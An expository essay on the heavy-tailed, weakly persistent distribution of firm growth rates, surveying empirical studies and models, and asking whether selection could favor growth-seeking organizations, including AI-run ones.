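# Heavy tails and low persistence in firm growth rates, and whether selection can favor growth-seeking organizations

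## What firm growth rates are and what selection on growth would require

Firm growth is the change in a business's size over time, usually measured by sales or number of employees. Economists who study whole populations of firms have repeatedly found two regularities. In any year, most firms barely change in size while a few grow or shrink enormously, and a firm's growth in one year poorly predicts its growth in the next. Both regularities make growth look much like luck. Yet many organizations pursue growth on purpose, and it seems natural that they would make up a growing share of the economy. If growth is mostly luck, can these organizations still come to dominate?

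*The Size and Growth of Firms* (Singh and Whittington, 1975) describes a school of thought about corporations run by salaried managers instead of their owners. It holds that these managers put growth ahead of profit when the two conflict. Large firms are the most likely to be controlled by managers, so they should grow faster than small ones. A rival view treats growth as chance, the combined effect of many independent forces. Singh and Whittington considered this view much more promising, partly because its predictions are precise enough to test.

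### Measuring growth

The growth rate of a firm is the change in the natural logarithm of its size over a stated period, one year unless stated otherwise. If S(t) is the firm's size in year t, then

g = ln S(t+1) − ln S(t) = ln [S(t+1) / S(t)].

A firm that goes from 100 to 120 employees in a year has a growth rate of ln(120/100) = 0.18. If it falls back to 100 the next year, its growth rate is −0.18 and the two rates sum to zero, whereas the percentage changes, 20% and −16.7%, sum to 3.3%. The two measures nearly agree for small changes but differ for large ones: doubling is a growth rate of 0.69 but a 100% increase, and halving is a growth rate of −0.69 but a 50% decrease.

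A firm that closes has size zero, and zero has no logarithm, so studies of log growth rates include only firms that survived the period. A firm's growth rate also depends on how size is measured, since a firm can double its sales without hiring anyone.

### Gibrat's law

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's proportional growth is independent of its size. Under this rule, known as Gibrat's law or the law of proportionate effect, a firm with ten employees and a firm with ten thousand have the same chance of growing by 10%. In its simplest form, the law also makes successive growth rates independent of each other, so high growth in one year does not change the chance of high growth in the next.

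It is not settled which firms the law covers. *Gibrat's Law*, by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, follows the economist Edwin Mansfield in distinguishing three versions. The first covers every firm in an industry and counts a firm that disappears as having shrunk by 100%. The second covers only firms that survive. The third covers only firms above the minimum efficient scale, the size at which a firm can produce about as cheaply as its larger rivals. Tests of these versions can give different results on the same data. If small firms close more often than large ones, measuring only the survivors will make small firms seem to grow faster than they do as a group.

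The law leads to a definite prediction about firm sizes in a few lines. Let ε(1), ε(2) and so on be the proportional shocks that hit a firm in successive years, so that 0.05 is a gain of 5%. Its size after t years is its starting size multiplied by all of them:

S(t) = S(0) × (1 + ε(1)) × (1 + ε(2)) × … × (1 + ε(t)).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln S(t) = ln S(0) + ln(1 + ε(1)) + ln(1 + ε(2)) + … + ln(1 + ε(t)).

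By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent shocks is approximately normal if no single shock dominates the total. After enough years, the logarithm of firm size is therefore approximately normal, which means that firm size itself is approximately lognormal. This distribution has a long right tail, with many small firms and a few very large ones.

Chance alone can produce large differences in firm size. In a hypothetical case, a thousand firms start with 100 employees each and have independent yearly growth rates with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Variances of independent shocks add, so after 25 years the standard deviation of log size is 0.2 × √25 = 1. The median firm still has about 100 employees, but about ten firms have more than 1,000, and the largest tenth employ nearly 40% of all the workers. Only chance separates the largest firms from the rest in this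 example, so it would be a mistake to credit ambition for their growth even if they all had ambitious managers.

The spread also keeps widening, so the law in its strong form implies ever greater concentration in a fixed population of firms, as Singh and Whittington point out. They draw three testable predictions from the law. Average growth should be the same in every size class, the dispersion of growth rates around that average should also be the same, and growth in one period should be unrelated to growth in the next.

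The argument above about growth over a quarter-century also applies to a single year. If the year is divided into many short intervals, each with its own small shock, the annual growth rate is a sum of many small independent pieces and should follow a normal distribution. Arata (2014), in *Firm Growth and Laplace Distribution*, separates three assumptions behind this prediction. The first two, that growth is independent of size and that successive growth rates are independent, make up Gibrat's law proper. This independence has to hold within the year as well as between years. The third is that growth consists of many small shocks that satisfy the conditions of the central limit theorem. It can fail while the other two hold, for example when a firm's growth in a year depends mostly on one contract or one product.

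### Normal, Laplace and the family that holds both

The usual alternative to the normal distribution in this field is the Laplace distribution, which has the density

f(x) = exp(−|x − m| / a) / (2a),

where m is the center and a sets the width. Its variance is 2a². Each step of length a away from the center divides the density by the same factor, about 2.7. In a normal distribution each further step cuts the density by more than the step before, and so extreme values quickly become next to impossible. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis the normal density is a downward-opening parabola and the Laplace density is two straight lines that meet in a peak, like a tent. Observed growth rates look much more like the tent.

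One way to construct a Laplace variable, which Arata uses, is to draw a gain and a loss independently from the same exponential distribution and subtract the loss from the gain. A fair comparison with the normal distribution requires equal variances, so the comparison below uses them.

| Distance from the mean | Probability of a larger change, normal | Probability of a larger change, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
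| 1 standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.00006 | 0.0035 |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.000000002 | 0.0002 |

Among 100,000 firms, about six a year would have a change beyond four standard deviations under the normal distribution, compared with about 350 under the Laplace. The Laplace has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than under a normal distribution with the same variance. It also puts fewer firms outside one standard deviation, and its central peak is about 1.8 times as high. Under the Laplace, more firms therefore barely change, more change drastically, and fewer fall in between.

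Real data need not follow either shape exactly, so researchers often fit a wider family, the Subbotin or exponential power distribution, and see where the data fall within it. In the form Arata gives, its density is

f(x) = exp(−|(x − m) / a|^b / b) / [2a · b^(1/b) · Γ(1 + 1/b)],

where Γ is the gamma function and the whole denominator only serves to make the probabilities sum to one. The parameter to watch is b. At b = 2 the formula reduces to the normal distribution, at b = 1 to the Laplace, and below 1 the peak is sharper and the tails heavier still. An estimate of b therefore condenses the shape of a whole distribution into one number, though it remains a description and leaves open what produced the shape.

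### One year and the next

A distribution of growth rates for a single year doesn't show whether the same firms grow fastest every year. The usual measure of this is autocorrelation, the correlation between a firm's growth in one period and its growth in an earlier one. Suppose firms grow by 0.02 on average in each of two years, with the same spread in both, and one firm grew by 0.32 in the first year, 0.30 above the average. If the autocorrelation is 0.1, the best straight-line forecast of its growth in the second year is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.05. If it is zero, the forecast is the average, 0.02, and if it is −0.1, the forecast is −0.01, a slight shrinkage. An autocorrelation of 0.1 also means that first-year growth accounts for only 1% of the variance in second-year growth, since the share is the square of the correlation.

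Persistent growth could also violate Gibrat's law by making growth depend on size. Other things being equal, the firms that are large today would tend to be those that grew in the past and will grow in the future. Singh and Whittington give this as a reason to expect the two parts of the law to hold or fail together, but caution that other forces could offset the effect.

### What selection needs

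People who argue about whether growth-seekers will take over tend to confuse wanting growth with achieving it and with becoming more common through it. Growth-seeking is a disposition to choose expansion when it competes with other aims, such as paying out profits or staying independent. A firm with that disposition can go bankrupt by opening too many branches, and a maker of surgical masks can grow tenfold in an epidemic without having sought growth. When a growth-seeking firm does expand its workforce tenfold, the trait's share of employment rises, but its share of firms stays the same because there is still just one such firm.

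Selection here means a change in how common a trait is, caused by differences in how fast its carriers expand, how long they survive or how often others copy them. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and fitness (an individual's contribution to future generations) is heritable. These principles can apply outside biology because they allow any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance. Selection also does not require competition for scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still becomes the more common one. Selection could likewise act on firms in separate markets that do not compete with each other.

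Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrects Lewontin's last principle by pointing out that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. Suppose tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Similarly, suppose growth-seeking firms grow faster than other firms during a single boom and no faster afterwards. On average, they keep the larger share they gained, so the trait remains more common for as long as the firms' disposition lasts, even if their growth rates show no persistence after the boom. A low autocorrelation of growth therefore does not rule out selection by itself.

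Adapted to organizations, the conditions are these:

1. Organizations differ in how strongly they seek growth.
2. The disposition lasts within an organization, or other organizations copy it.
3. The disposition affects how fast its carriers expand, how long they survive or how often others copy them.

The second condition allows inexact copying. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals, and a spin-off whose founders learned the business at a growth-seeking parent could meet that standard. The third condition depends on how quickly individuals reproduce as well as how many offspring they leave. In another of his examples, every individual splits into two, but one type does so every day and the other every two days. The first type doubles in number each day while the second grows by a factor of about 1.4, even though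 every individual leaves the same number of offspring.

Whether survival alone should count as selection is a matter of definition. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which nobody reproduces and one type dies of disease faster than another, so the mix of types changes. He largely agrees with those who would call this only a part of evolution by natural selection. In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) describe two kinds of social selection. Subset selection removes members from an existing population, while generative selection also adds new ones. The wider definition suits firms, because closure, expansion and imitation happen at the same time.

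Heavy tails and low persistence matter for the second and third conditions, but not the first. If a few huge jumps supply much of all growth, and firms get them regardless of what they were trying to do, then chance can obscure a small average advantage for growth-seekers. A jump can also destroy the trait it rewards, because a firm that triples its staff in two years, or is sold because of its success, may not make decisions the way it did before. But growth-seekers may be the firms that make the bets that produce jumps, in which case the heavy tail is how growth-seeking leads to faster growth. The shape of the distribution alone cannot show whether jumps depend on seeking growth.

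Low persistence is similarly ambiguous. Dispositions may not last, which would violate the second condition, or they may last but have little effect on growth in any one year compared with everything else that happens to a firm. In the latter case, the weak effect might still add up over decades. Researchers cannot easily distinguish the two cases using growth rates alone, without a direct measure of the disposition.

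AI-run organizations, in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, might meet these conditions differently from firms run by people. An ordinary firm's drive to grow comes from its founders, managers and habits, and it can fade as people leave. Much of an AI system's disposition comes from its trained parameters and instructions, so another organization that installs the same system with the same instructions starts with much the same disposition. If that disposition leaned toward growth, even slightly and unintentionally, it could last longer and be copied more accurately than a founder's ambition, giving a small advantage more time to accumulate. But an owner can also replace the system quickly. And if most organizations ran the same system under similar instructions, there would be little variation in the trait for selection to act on.

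## The shape of annual growth rates across firms

Researchers described how unevenly firms grow decades before anyone fitted a curve to their growth rates. In a 1926 study of British textile firms, Ashton wrote that "in their growth they obey no one law": a few expanded steadily, and others grew by a sudden leap. In 1962 Little found far more extreme growth rates than a normal distribution would produce and said he knew of no plausible hypothesis to explain them. Coad (2011), in *Firms as Bundles of Discrete Resources*, quotes both as forerunners of the later measurements.

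Those measurements began with a group of mostly physicists at Boston University. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (Stanley, Amaral and colleagues, 1996) covered all publicly traded US manufacturers between 1975 and 1991. Among firms with similar sales, annual growth rates had the tent shape of a Laplace distribution. *Scaling behavior in economics* (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1996) gave more detailed evidence for 1974 to 1993, using Compustat, a database of the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. The researchers corrected sales for inflation and sorted firms into classes, each spanning an eightfold range of sales. The three classes they plotted run from about $2 million to about $1 billion in yearly sales. Growth rates form a tent in each class, and the tent is narrower for larger firms. The pattern is much the same in each single year.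 The tails are somewhat heavier than a Laplace distribution's, which puts the data even further from a normal distribution.

When Amaral and colleagues rescaled growth rates by the mean and spread of each size class, the distributions for the different classes fell roughly on a single curve, for employees as well as for sales. Standard theory, which starts from production technology, gives no reason to expect car makers, paper mills and drug companies to share one growth curve. A companion paper, also titled *Scaling behavior in economics*, reports the tent-shaped distribution for growth over fixed periods of several years.

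### Beyond listed American manufacturers

Listed manufacturers are a small and unusual part of an economy. Combining many industries could also create a regular shape that no single industry has. Bottazzi and Secchi (2005), in *On the Laplace Distribution of Firm Growth Rates*, tested for this with Italian statistical office records from 1989 to 1996 on manufacturers with at least 20 employees. They split the firms into 55 narrow sectors, such as shoes, furniture and metal coating, and measured each firm's sales relative to its sector's average. They then fitted the Subbotin family to each sector. Almost 80% of the estimates of b fall between 0.85 and 1.2, near the Laplace value of 1 and far from the normal value of 2. The distribution of firm sizes, by contrast, varies strongly from sector to sector.

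An estimate of b from a few hundred firms is noisy, so the estimates would scatter around 1 even if every sector followed the Laplace distribution exactly. Bottazzi and Secchi simulated 55 such sectors to see how much scatter to expect, and the estimates from the real sectors scatter more. The Laplace distribution is therefore a good approximation for most Italian sectors, but it doesn't hold exactly for all of them.

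The broadest American evidence comes from *Firm Size Dynamics of Industries* (Teitelbaum and Axtell, 2005), a study for the US Small Business Administration. It uses census tabulations on nearly 6 million establishments, which are single places of business such as a shop or a plant, and measures growth as the change in an establishment's number of employees from 1998 to 1999. The Laplace distribution fits better than the normal in all 20 sectors. The measure of fit is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the curve. In manufacturing, this gap is 0.13 for the Laplace and 0.32 for the normal, though 0.13 is still large with so much data. For all establishments together, the Laplace curve matches the tails well but underestimates the number of establishments near zero growth, and a Subbotin curve with b of about 0.7 fits better. For finance, b is about 0.4.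 The study's table of tail probabilities exaggerates the contrast between the Laplace and the normal because the calculation gives the Laplace twice the variance.

Jaimovich, Terry and Vincent (2023), in *The Empirical Distribution of Firm Dynamics and Its Macro Implications*, studied the revenue of about one million listed and unlisted Spanish firms from 2005 to 2014, after removing average differences between sectors and between years. They report that growth rates had a kurtosis of 29.2, compared with 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Subbotin distribution with a kurtosis of 29.2 would have a b slightly below 0.5. At b = 0.5, about 1,000 firms in 100,000 would have growth rates more than four standard deviations from the mean in a given year, nearly three times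 as many as under the Laplace.

A few firms can dominate a kurtosis estimate because it raises deviations to the fourth power. In *Gibrat's Law Redux*, Mundt, Milaković and Alfarano (2014) traced the most extreme kurtosis values, in four separate years, to one company each. They followed 522 non-bank American companies that remained listed from 1980 to 2011. Their estimates of b are 0.74 for sales and 0.62 for employees, so the growth rates of these long-lived firms also have a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Laplace distribution.

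A September 2025 revision of the Spanish study, *The Empirical Distribution of Firm Dynamics and Its Macro Implications* (Berlingieri, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2025), reports the same kurtosis of 29.2 and finds heavy tails in Italy, Portugal, France and Norway too. Differences in firm age do not explain the heavy tails.

| Study | Firms and period | Size measure | Fitted shape |
|---|---|---|---|
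| Stanley and colleagues | Listed US manufacturers, 1975–1991 | Sales | Laplace among firms of similar size |
| Amaral and colleagues | Listed US manufacturers, 1974–1993 | Sales, employees, assets and two cost or capital measures | Laplace with somewhat heavier wings |
| Bottazzi and Secchi | Italian manufacturers with 20 or more employees, 1989–1996 | Sales | b from 0.85 to 1.2 in almost 80% of sectors |
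| Teitelbaum and Axtell | Nearly 6 million US establishments, 1998–1999 | Employees | b about 0.7 overall, 0.4 in finance |
| Mundt and colleagues | 522 long-lived US listed firms, 1980–2011 | Sales; employees | b = 0.74; b = 0.62 |
| Jaimovich and colleagues | About 1 million Spanish firms, 2005–2014 | Revenue | Kurtosis of 29.2 |

No study in the table supports the normal distribution. Where the Laplace fits poorly, its tails are usually still too thin, though heavier than the normal's. Coad notes that French manufacturers also have heavier tails than the Laplace, and Fu and colleagues and, later, Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud argue for heavier tails in general. The distribution can also be asymmetric. In Danish data that Coad cites, the Laplace fits the upper tail better than the lower one.

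### What the shape changes in an economic model

Macroeconomists commonly assume that a firm's log revenue next year, measured from the average, is a fixed fraction of this year's plus a normally distributed shock. In the Spanish data the fraction is 0.94. Jaimovich and colleagues compared this assumption with firms' actual moves. Firms in the middle of the revenue distribution are more likely to stay there than the assumption implies, and also more likely to jump to an extreme. Firms at the extremes, especially the smallest, are more likely to move back toward the middle. Current revenue therefore predicts a firm's long-run prospects less well than the assumption implies, and firms' expected lifetime revenues are closer together, especially at low revenues, where firms are most likely to close.

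In a standard model of firms that enter, operate and close, the effects of two subsidies depend on whether shocks are normally distributed or follow the observed changes. Closures respond more strongly to the subsidies with the observed changes. A subsidy to every operating firm then keeps more unprofitable firms alive, so total output rises less than under normal shocks. A subsidy to new firms causes more weak firms to close, so output rises more than under normal shocks. The distribution of shocks therefore affects how strongly the market selects among firms, but selection in this model acts on profitability, not on a wish to grow.

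Berlingieri and colleagues find that a more flexible formula with non-normal shocks predicts revenue somewhat better than the usual one, but less well than the observed frequencies of moves. They also find that, consistent with the model, when sales growth weakens, closure rates rise more in real sectors where expected lifetime revenues are bunched more closely together.

### Volatility falls slowly with size

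The width of the tent depends on how large the firms are. If σ(S) is the standard deviation of growth rates among firms of size S, Amaral and colleagues find that

σ(S) ∝ S^(−β),

with β = 0.20 ± 0.03 for sales and 0.18 ± 0.03 for employees. The relation holds over eight orders of magnitude in sales, and it looks the same in two subsets of industries.

This contradicts Singh and Whittington's prediction, drawn from Gibrat's law, that growth rates should be equally dispersed in every size class. They also drew from the law the prediction that average growth should not depend on size, and the same data show no significant dependence. The law also implies that firm sizes spread out over time, but among listed manufacturers the spread stayed about the same for 20 years. Amaral and colleagues suggest that this is because new companies enter and old ones leave, which Gibrat's assumptions leave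 out.

The benchmark for β comes from a simple argument about diversification. Suppose a firm consists of n equal parts whose growth rates are independent, each with standard deviation σ₀. For small changes, the firm's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates. The variance of an average of n independent quantities is 1/n of the variance of each, so

σ(firm) = σ₀ / √n.

If larger firms just have more parts of the same size, n is proportional to S, and volatility falls as S^(−0.5). If all the parts moved together, volatility would not fall with size.

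The data lie between the two. A firm 100 times larger than another has 100^(−0.2) = 0.40 of its volatility, whereas it would have 100^(−0.5) = 0.10 if its parts grew independently. If the smaller firm's growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.30, the larger firm's have one of 0.12, compared with 0.03 under independence. Noise therefore makes a growth advantage hard to detect even in large firms. An advantage of 0.02 a year is only a sixth of the larger firm's standard deviation, but it would be two thirds if the parts were independent.

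An obvious explanation is that the parts of a firm share managers, customers and a reputation, and so tend to grow together. But a fixed degree of correlation does not produce the observed relation. If every pair of parts has correlation r, then

σ²(firm) = σ₀² × [1/n + r × (1 − 1/n)].

If a firm has 100 equal parts, a correlation of r = 0.15 between them reproduces the observed volatility, which is 40% of a single part's. With 10,000 parts, the same correlation gives 39%, because fluctuations that all parts share never average out, but the observed relation gives 16%. Either the correlation weakens as firms grow, or the assumption of equal parts is wrong. For example, a firm that earns most of its revenue from one product is poorly diversified, however many small products it also sells.

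Growth rates are less volatile in larger firms, and Teitelbaum and Axtell expected the same of establishments. They found instead that the variance of establishment growth rates is roughly constant across size classes and rises slightly with size. A large plant may be no more diversified than a small one, in which case the decline among firms comes from owning many plants and products. This explanation is tentative because the data link establishments to their owners imperfectly and cover a single year at the height of the dot-com boom.

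The exponent also differs between samples of firms. Mundt and colleagues estimate it at −0.10 for sales and employees and −0.06 for total assets among their long-lived companies. At −0.10, a firm a hundred times larger than another is 63% as volatile. By contrast, *Universal fluctuations in growth dynamics of economic systems* (2017) claims that the same scaling laws hold across sectors and also form in new industries. Because estimates vary, it is safer to treat −0.2 as typical of listed US manufacturers than as a constant. The finding that volatility falls much more slowly than S^(−0.5) is better supported. Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, still calls it the crucial finding for explaining why shocks to very large firms can move a whole economy.

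### Is the tent an artifact?

The most serious concern is that the heavy tails come from pooling different firms. A mixture of normal distributions with different variances has heavy tails, as Bouchaud points out for financial returns. Suppose half of all firms have normally distributed growth rates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other half have a standard deviation of 0.5. The kurtosis of the pool is 5.6, close to the Laplace value of 6, though no individual firm's growth rates have heavy tails. If the variances of individual firms followed an exponential distribution, the pool would be exactly Laplace.

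Pooling across sectors, years or size classes cannot explain the tent shape, because Bottazzi and Secchi found it within narrow sectors, and Amaral and colleagues found it within single years and size classes. Their size classes are wide, but the variation in size within them matters little. With β = 0.2, volatility changes by a factor of only 1.5 across an eightfold range of sales. If firms were spread evenly over the logarithm of size within a class, and each had normal growth rates, the kurtosis of the class would be about 3.2, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

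Pooling affects how well the Laplace fits. When Mundt and colleagues divided growth rates by the volatility typical of each firm's size, their estimates of b moved closer to 1, so mixing firms of different sizes had caused part of the excess over the Laplace. For growth in stock market value, they found b = 1.01 with all years pooled, but the distribution's width and shape fluctuate a great deal from year to year, and they suspect that pooling the years produced the Laplace fit.

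Differences between individual firms are harder to rule out. Two furniture makers with equal sales could have very different volatility if one supplies a retail chain with steady demand and the other depends on a few large orders. Sorting by size and sector puts both in the same group, so a mixture of stable and volatile firms could still explain much of the tent shape.

Mergers and spin-offs can sharply change a firm's recorded size even when the underlying businesses have not grown or shrunk. Philip Morris became a major food seller by acquiring General Foods, and AT&T shrank when it split off its manufacturing and computer divisions. Inkoom's bachelor's thesis, *Distributional Properties of Firms' Growth and the role of the Financial Structure* (2013), makes the most direct attempt to remove such cases. It covers 4,596 Italian firms that operated throughout 1987–2006, excludes those that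 merged or changed structure, and finds the Laplace shape robust. However, it seems to have missed some cases. The largest employer in the panel had 17,880 workers in 2002 and 53,130 in 2003, which looks like a reorganization. The establishment data are better evidence. Establishment growth rates also have heavy tails, and a shop does not gain staff merely because its owner buys another company.

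Employment comes in whole numbers, which distorts the distribution of growth rates for tiny businesses. The smallest possible increase for a firm with one employee is 0.69, the log change from one worker to two, and for a firm with five it is 0.18. A business that needs 5% more labor may hire nobody this year and add a full position later. This produces too many zeros and some large changes. The median American firm has only two or three employees, so the effect probably explains some of the excess of establishments near zero growth over what the Laplace curve predicts. It cannot explain the tent shape of the distribution for sales growth, or for employment growth in large corporations.

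The choice between sales and employment still matters for large firms. Amaral and colleagues got similar results with all their size measures, but among the long-lived companies, employment growth has a sharper peak and heavier tails than sales growth. Mundt and colleagues reject the Laplace distribution for employment in every year and for sales in about 87% of years. Perhaps firms keep the same number of staff through small changes in demand and then adjust it in large steps, which would make employment growth more uneven than sales growth even without rounding.

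All of these distributions leave out closures. This cannot create the tent's left tail, because it removes some of the worst outcomes, but it could mislead anyone who looks for growth-seekers in the right tail. If ambitious firms take larger risks, those that fail badly will close and drop out of the data, while the successful ones remain. Jaimovich and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chance of closure separately at each level of revenue, and find that it is highest for firms with the least revenue.

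### The same tent from different economies

One year's distribution of growth rates does not identify which firms make the large moves. The same tent-shaped distribution could arise if a fixed group of volatile firms made nearly all the large moves, up in some years and down in others, or if every firm had the same small chance of a large move each year.

Arithmetic rules out a third possibility, that the same firms make the largest gains every year. The growth rates of American establishments have a variance of 0.20, so a gain of four standard deviations is a growth rate of 1.8, or a sixfold increase. An establishment that started with ten workers and grew this much every year would have more than 75,000 after five years. A small lasting advantage is still possible. If growth-seekers grew by 0.02 a year more than other firms, their distribution of growth rates would shift to the right by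 less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, too little to notice in a graph. Yet after 50 years, they would be 2.7 times as large as they would have been without the advantage.

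## Models that produce heavy tails, and how they fare against data

Several models generate a heavy-tailed distribution of growth rates from firms that are identical or differ only because of past luck, so heavy tails do not require firms with unusual talent or ambition. The models differ in where large changes come from and in what they imply about whether this year's growth predicts next year's.

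### Opportunities that cluster

Bottazzi and Secchi model an industry of N identical firms in which M business opportunities appear each year. An opportunity is any event that makes a firm grow or shrink, such as a new technology, a shift in demand or a reorganization. The shape of the growth distribution depends on how the opportunities are divided among the firms.

The obvious rule gives each opportunity to a firm picked at random, with equal chances every time. Firms then get similar numbers of opportunities, and their growth rates are approximately normal. Bottazzi and Secchi instead make every possible division of the opportunities equally likely, which sounds just as neutral but gives very different results. Drawing balls from an urn gives the same probabilities. The urn starts with one ball for each firm. Each time a ball is drawn at random, its firm gets an opportunity, and the ball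 goes back with another for the same firm. Winning one opportunity therefore makes a firm more likely to win the next.

Suppose firms A and B compete for two opportunities, and each has probability 1/2 of winning the first. If A wins it, the urn then holds two balls for A and one for B, so A wins the second with probability 2/3. A gets both with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, B gets both with the same probability, and they get one each in the remaining third of cases. One firm takes everything two thirds of the time, compared with half the time if the draws were independent. With three firms and four opportunities, one firm takes all four 20% of the time, compared with 4% under independent draws. With 100 firms and 10,000 opportunities, about one firm in seven gets more than 200, twice the average, which practically never happens under independent draws.

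Each opportunity adds a random shock, with mean zero and variance v₀, to the logarithm of the firm's size. A firm with h opportunities therefore has a growth rate with variance h × v₀. In a large industry with λ opportunities per firm on average, the probability that a firm gets h of them is

P(h) = λ^h / (1 + λ)^(h+1).

This is a geometric distribution, in which zero is the single most likely number. When λ is large, the variance h × v₀ follows an exponential distribution almost exactly, with mean v = λ × v₀. The pooled growth rates therefore follow a Laplace distribution. The proof uses the characteristic function, the average of exp(ikg) over all values of the growth rate g, which identifies a distribution uniquely. For a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V, it is exp(−k²V/2). Averaging this over all values of V gives

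∫ exp(−k²V/2) × exp(−V/v) / v dV = 1 / (1 + vk²/2),

which is the characteristic function of a Laplace distribution with width a = √(v/2). Bottazzi and Secchi prove that the shape of the individual shocks makes no difference in the limit. In their simulations, 100 firms with an average of 16 opportunities each already come close to it.

A lasting mix of stable and volatile firms could produce the same pool. In this model, all firms have the same prospects, and the pool arises because some happen to win many opportunities in a given year. The shocks average zero, so these firms are as likely to shrink sharply as to grow sharply.

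The urn starts afresh every year, so growth in one year is uncorrelated with growth in the next. Arata considers this restart the model's weak point. Success breeds success within a year, then stops doing so at the end of the year for no stated reason. Arata argues that without the restart one lucky firm would end up with all the opportunities. That is too strong for the urn described above, in which each firm's share would settle at some random level. But a firm with a large share would keep getting many opportunities every year, so early luck would have a lasting effect.

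Coad finds it hard to reconcile strong positive feedback within a year with the slightly negative correlation between years that many studies report. He also doubts that competition matters so much. He cites Sutton's finding that the market shares of the two largest firms in Japanese industries move independently unless the pair holds at least 90% of the market, and Geroski and Gugler's finding that rivals' growth had no general effect on the growth of several thousand large European firms. This second objection is less serious, because in an industry with many firms the fixed total of opportunities hardly constrains any one of them. The heavy tails come from the assumption that opportunities cluster, which Bottazzi and Secchi openly justify by how well the result fits, so the fit is weak evidence for the assumption. The model also gives every firm the same distribution of growth rates, so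 it cannot explain why large firms are less volatile.

### Resources that come in lumps

Coad looks for the cause inside the firm. He builds on the economist Edith Penrose, who in 1959 described firms as collections of resources, such as supervisors and factories, that they cannot acquire in fractions. A firm that already uses its resources fully may therefore have to add several at once to grow a little.

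His simplest example is a hierarchy. If a supervisor can manage five people, a firm that hires one production worker has a one-in-five chance of finding all its supervisors fully occupied, and then it must hire another supervisor. That supervisor also needs a manager, and again there is a one-in-five chance that no manager has room. If each manager can handle α people, the probability that one new production worker leads to at least n hires in total is

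P(at least n hires) = α^(1−n).

With α = 5, a firm that adds 125 production workers one at a time will hire one person about 100 times, two people 20 times, three people 4 times, and four or more people once. Each additional person makes a hiring event about five times less likely, so the distribution has an exponential tail. Layoffs can make supervisors redundant in the same way, which produces the other side of the tent-shaped distribution.

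A spurt also creates spare capacity. After hiring a supervisor, the firm has room for four more workers, so its next hire cannot set off another spurt. If the last hire did not set off a spurt, the next hire has a 1/(α − 1) chance of doing so, or one in four. Growth is therefore negatively autocorrelated, most strongly after the largest spurts.

The mechanism can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of growth rates, but the changes are too small to explain why some firms double in size or lose half their staff in a year. A firm with 3,125 production workers and five people per manager employs about 3,900 people. Adding one worker could lead it to hire at most about six extra managers, a growth rate of less than 0.002.

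Coad's second model has larger lumps. A firm combines raw materials, workers, machines, supervisors and plants in fixed proportions, can buy each only in whole units, and chooses the most profitable combination. One plant has room for about 30 machines and 45 workers. Demand rises by exactly 1% every period, but output in the main simulation grew by at least 1% in only 77 of 200 periods, by at least 4% in 11, and by at least 8% in two. The model has no random element, so the bursts come from a firm responding sensibly to smooth demand. The autocorrelation of output growth is between −0.08 and −0.15, depending on how much the firm relies on labor or machines, though only −0.15 is clearly different from zero.

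Coad describes the second model as preliminary, because whole-number problems like this are hard to solve and he could not check how much the results depend on the settings. One more plant is a large step for a firm with two plants and a small step for a firm with fifty. Under this model, the heavy tails should therefore fade as firms grow, but they do not fade in the data.

### Firms as collections of products

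Another group of models treats a firm as a sum of sub-units, such as products, plants or customer groups, that grow and shrink separately. *The Growth of Business Firms* (Fu, Pammolli and colleagues, 2005) combined two kinds of proportional growth. In this model, a firm gains new products in proportion to the number it already has, and each product's sales rise or fall by a random percentage.

The model adds one product to the economy at each step. With a small probability b, the product starts a new firm. Otherwise it goes to an existing firm, with a probability proportional to that firm's number of products. In *A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates*, Pammolli, Fu and colleagues give the example of two firms, one with three products and the other with two. If the sixth product does not start a new firm, it goes to the larger firm with probability 3/5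 and to the smaller one with probability 2/5. Over time some firms accumulate many products, while many others have only one or two.

The growth rate of a firm with K products is approximately normal, with a variance of about V/K, where V depends on how unequal the products are and how much their sales fluctuate. Pooling firms with different values of K therefore means pooling normal distributions with different widths. When few products start new firms, the result is approximately

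P(g) = 2V / [√(g² + 2V) × (|g| + √(g² + 2V))²],

with g measured from the average. Near zero, this density has a sharp peak with straight sides, like the Laplace. Far from zero it approaches V/(2|g|³), a power law, so doubling the distance from the center always divides the density by eight. A Laplace density falls much faster than this in its tails. With V = 0.014, the value that Pammolli and colleagues fitted to drug companies, about 2.7% of firms would have a growth rate beyond ±0.5. Under a Laplace distribution with the same peak, only 0.25% would. Small firms with one or a few products supply the tails, and large firms with many products supply the center.

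Fu and colleagues tested this on 189,303 products sold by 7,184 drug companies in 21 countries from 1994 to 2004, on US listed companies from 1973 to 2004, and on the national output of 195 countries from 1960 to 2004. The same formula fits products, companies and countries, with a different V for each, and the density in the tails falls with an exponent of about 3. Among the drug companies, volatility falls with the number of products, K, as K^(−0.28), more slowly than the K^(−0.5) that would hold if the products were equal and independent.

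Volatility can decline this slowly even if a company's products grow independently, because product sales are so unequal that a few products determine how the company does. Assuming independent products and the inequality in the drug data, Fu and colleagues calculate that volatility should fall approximately as K^(−0.20) for companies with up to 1,000 products. A company would need more than 100,000 products before its growth rates became normally distributed.

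The explanation of the tails is less complete because it leaves open why product growth is heavy-tailed. Most of the drug companies have very few products, so the heavy tails of company growth come mainly from those of product growth. Fu and colleagues suggest that products are also collections of smaller units, such as customers, but their data do not cover those units.

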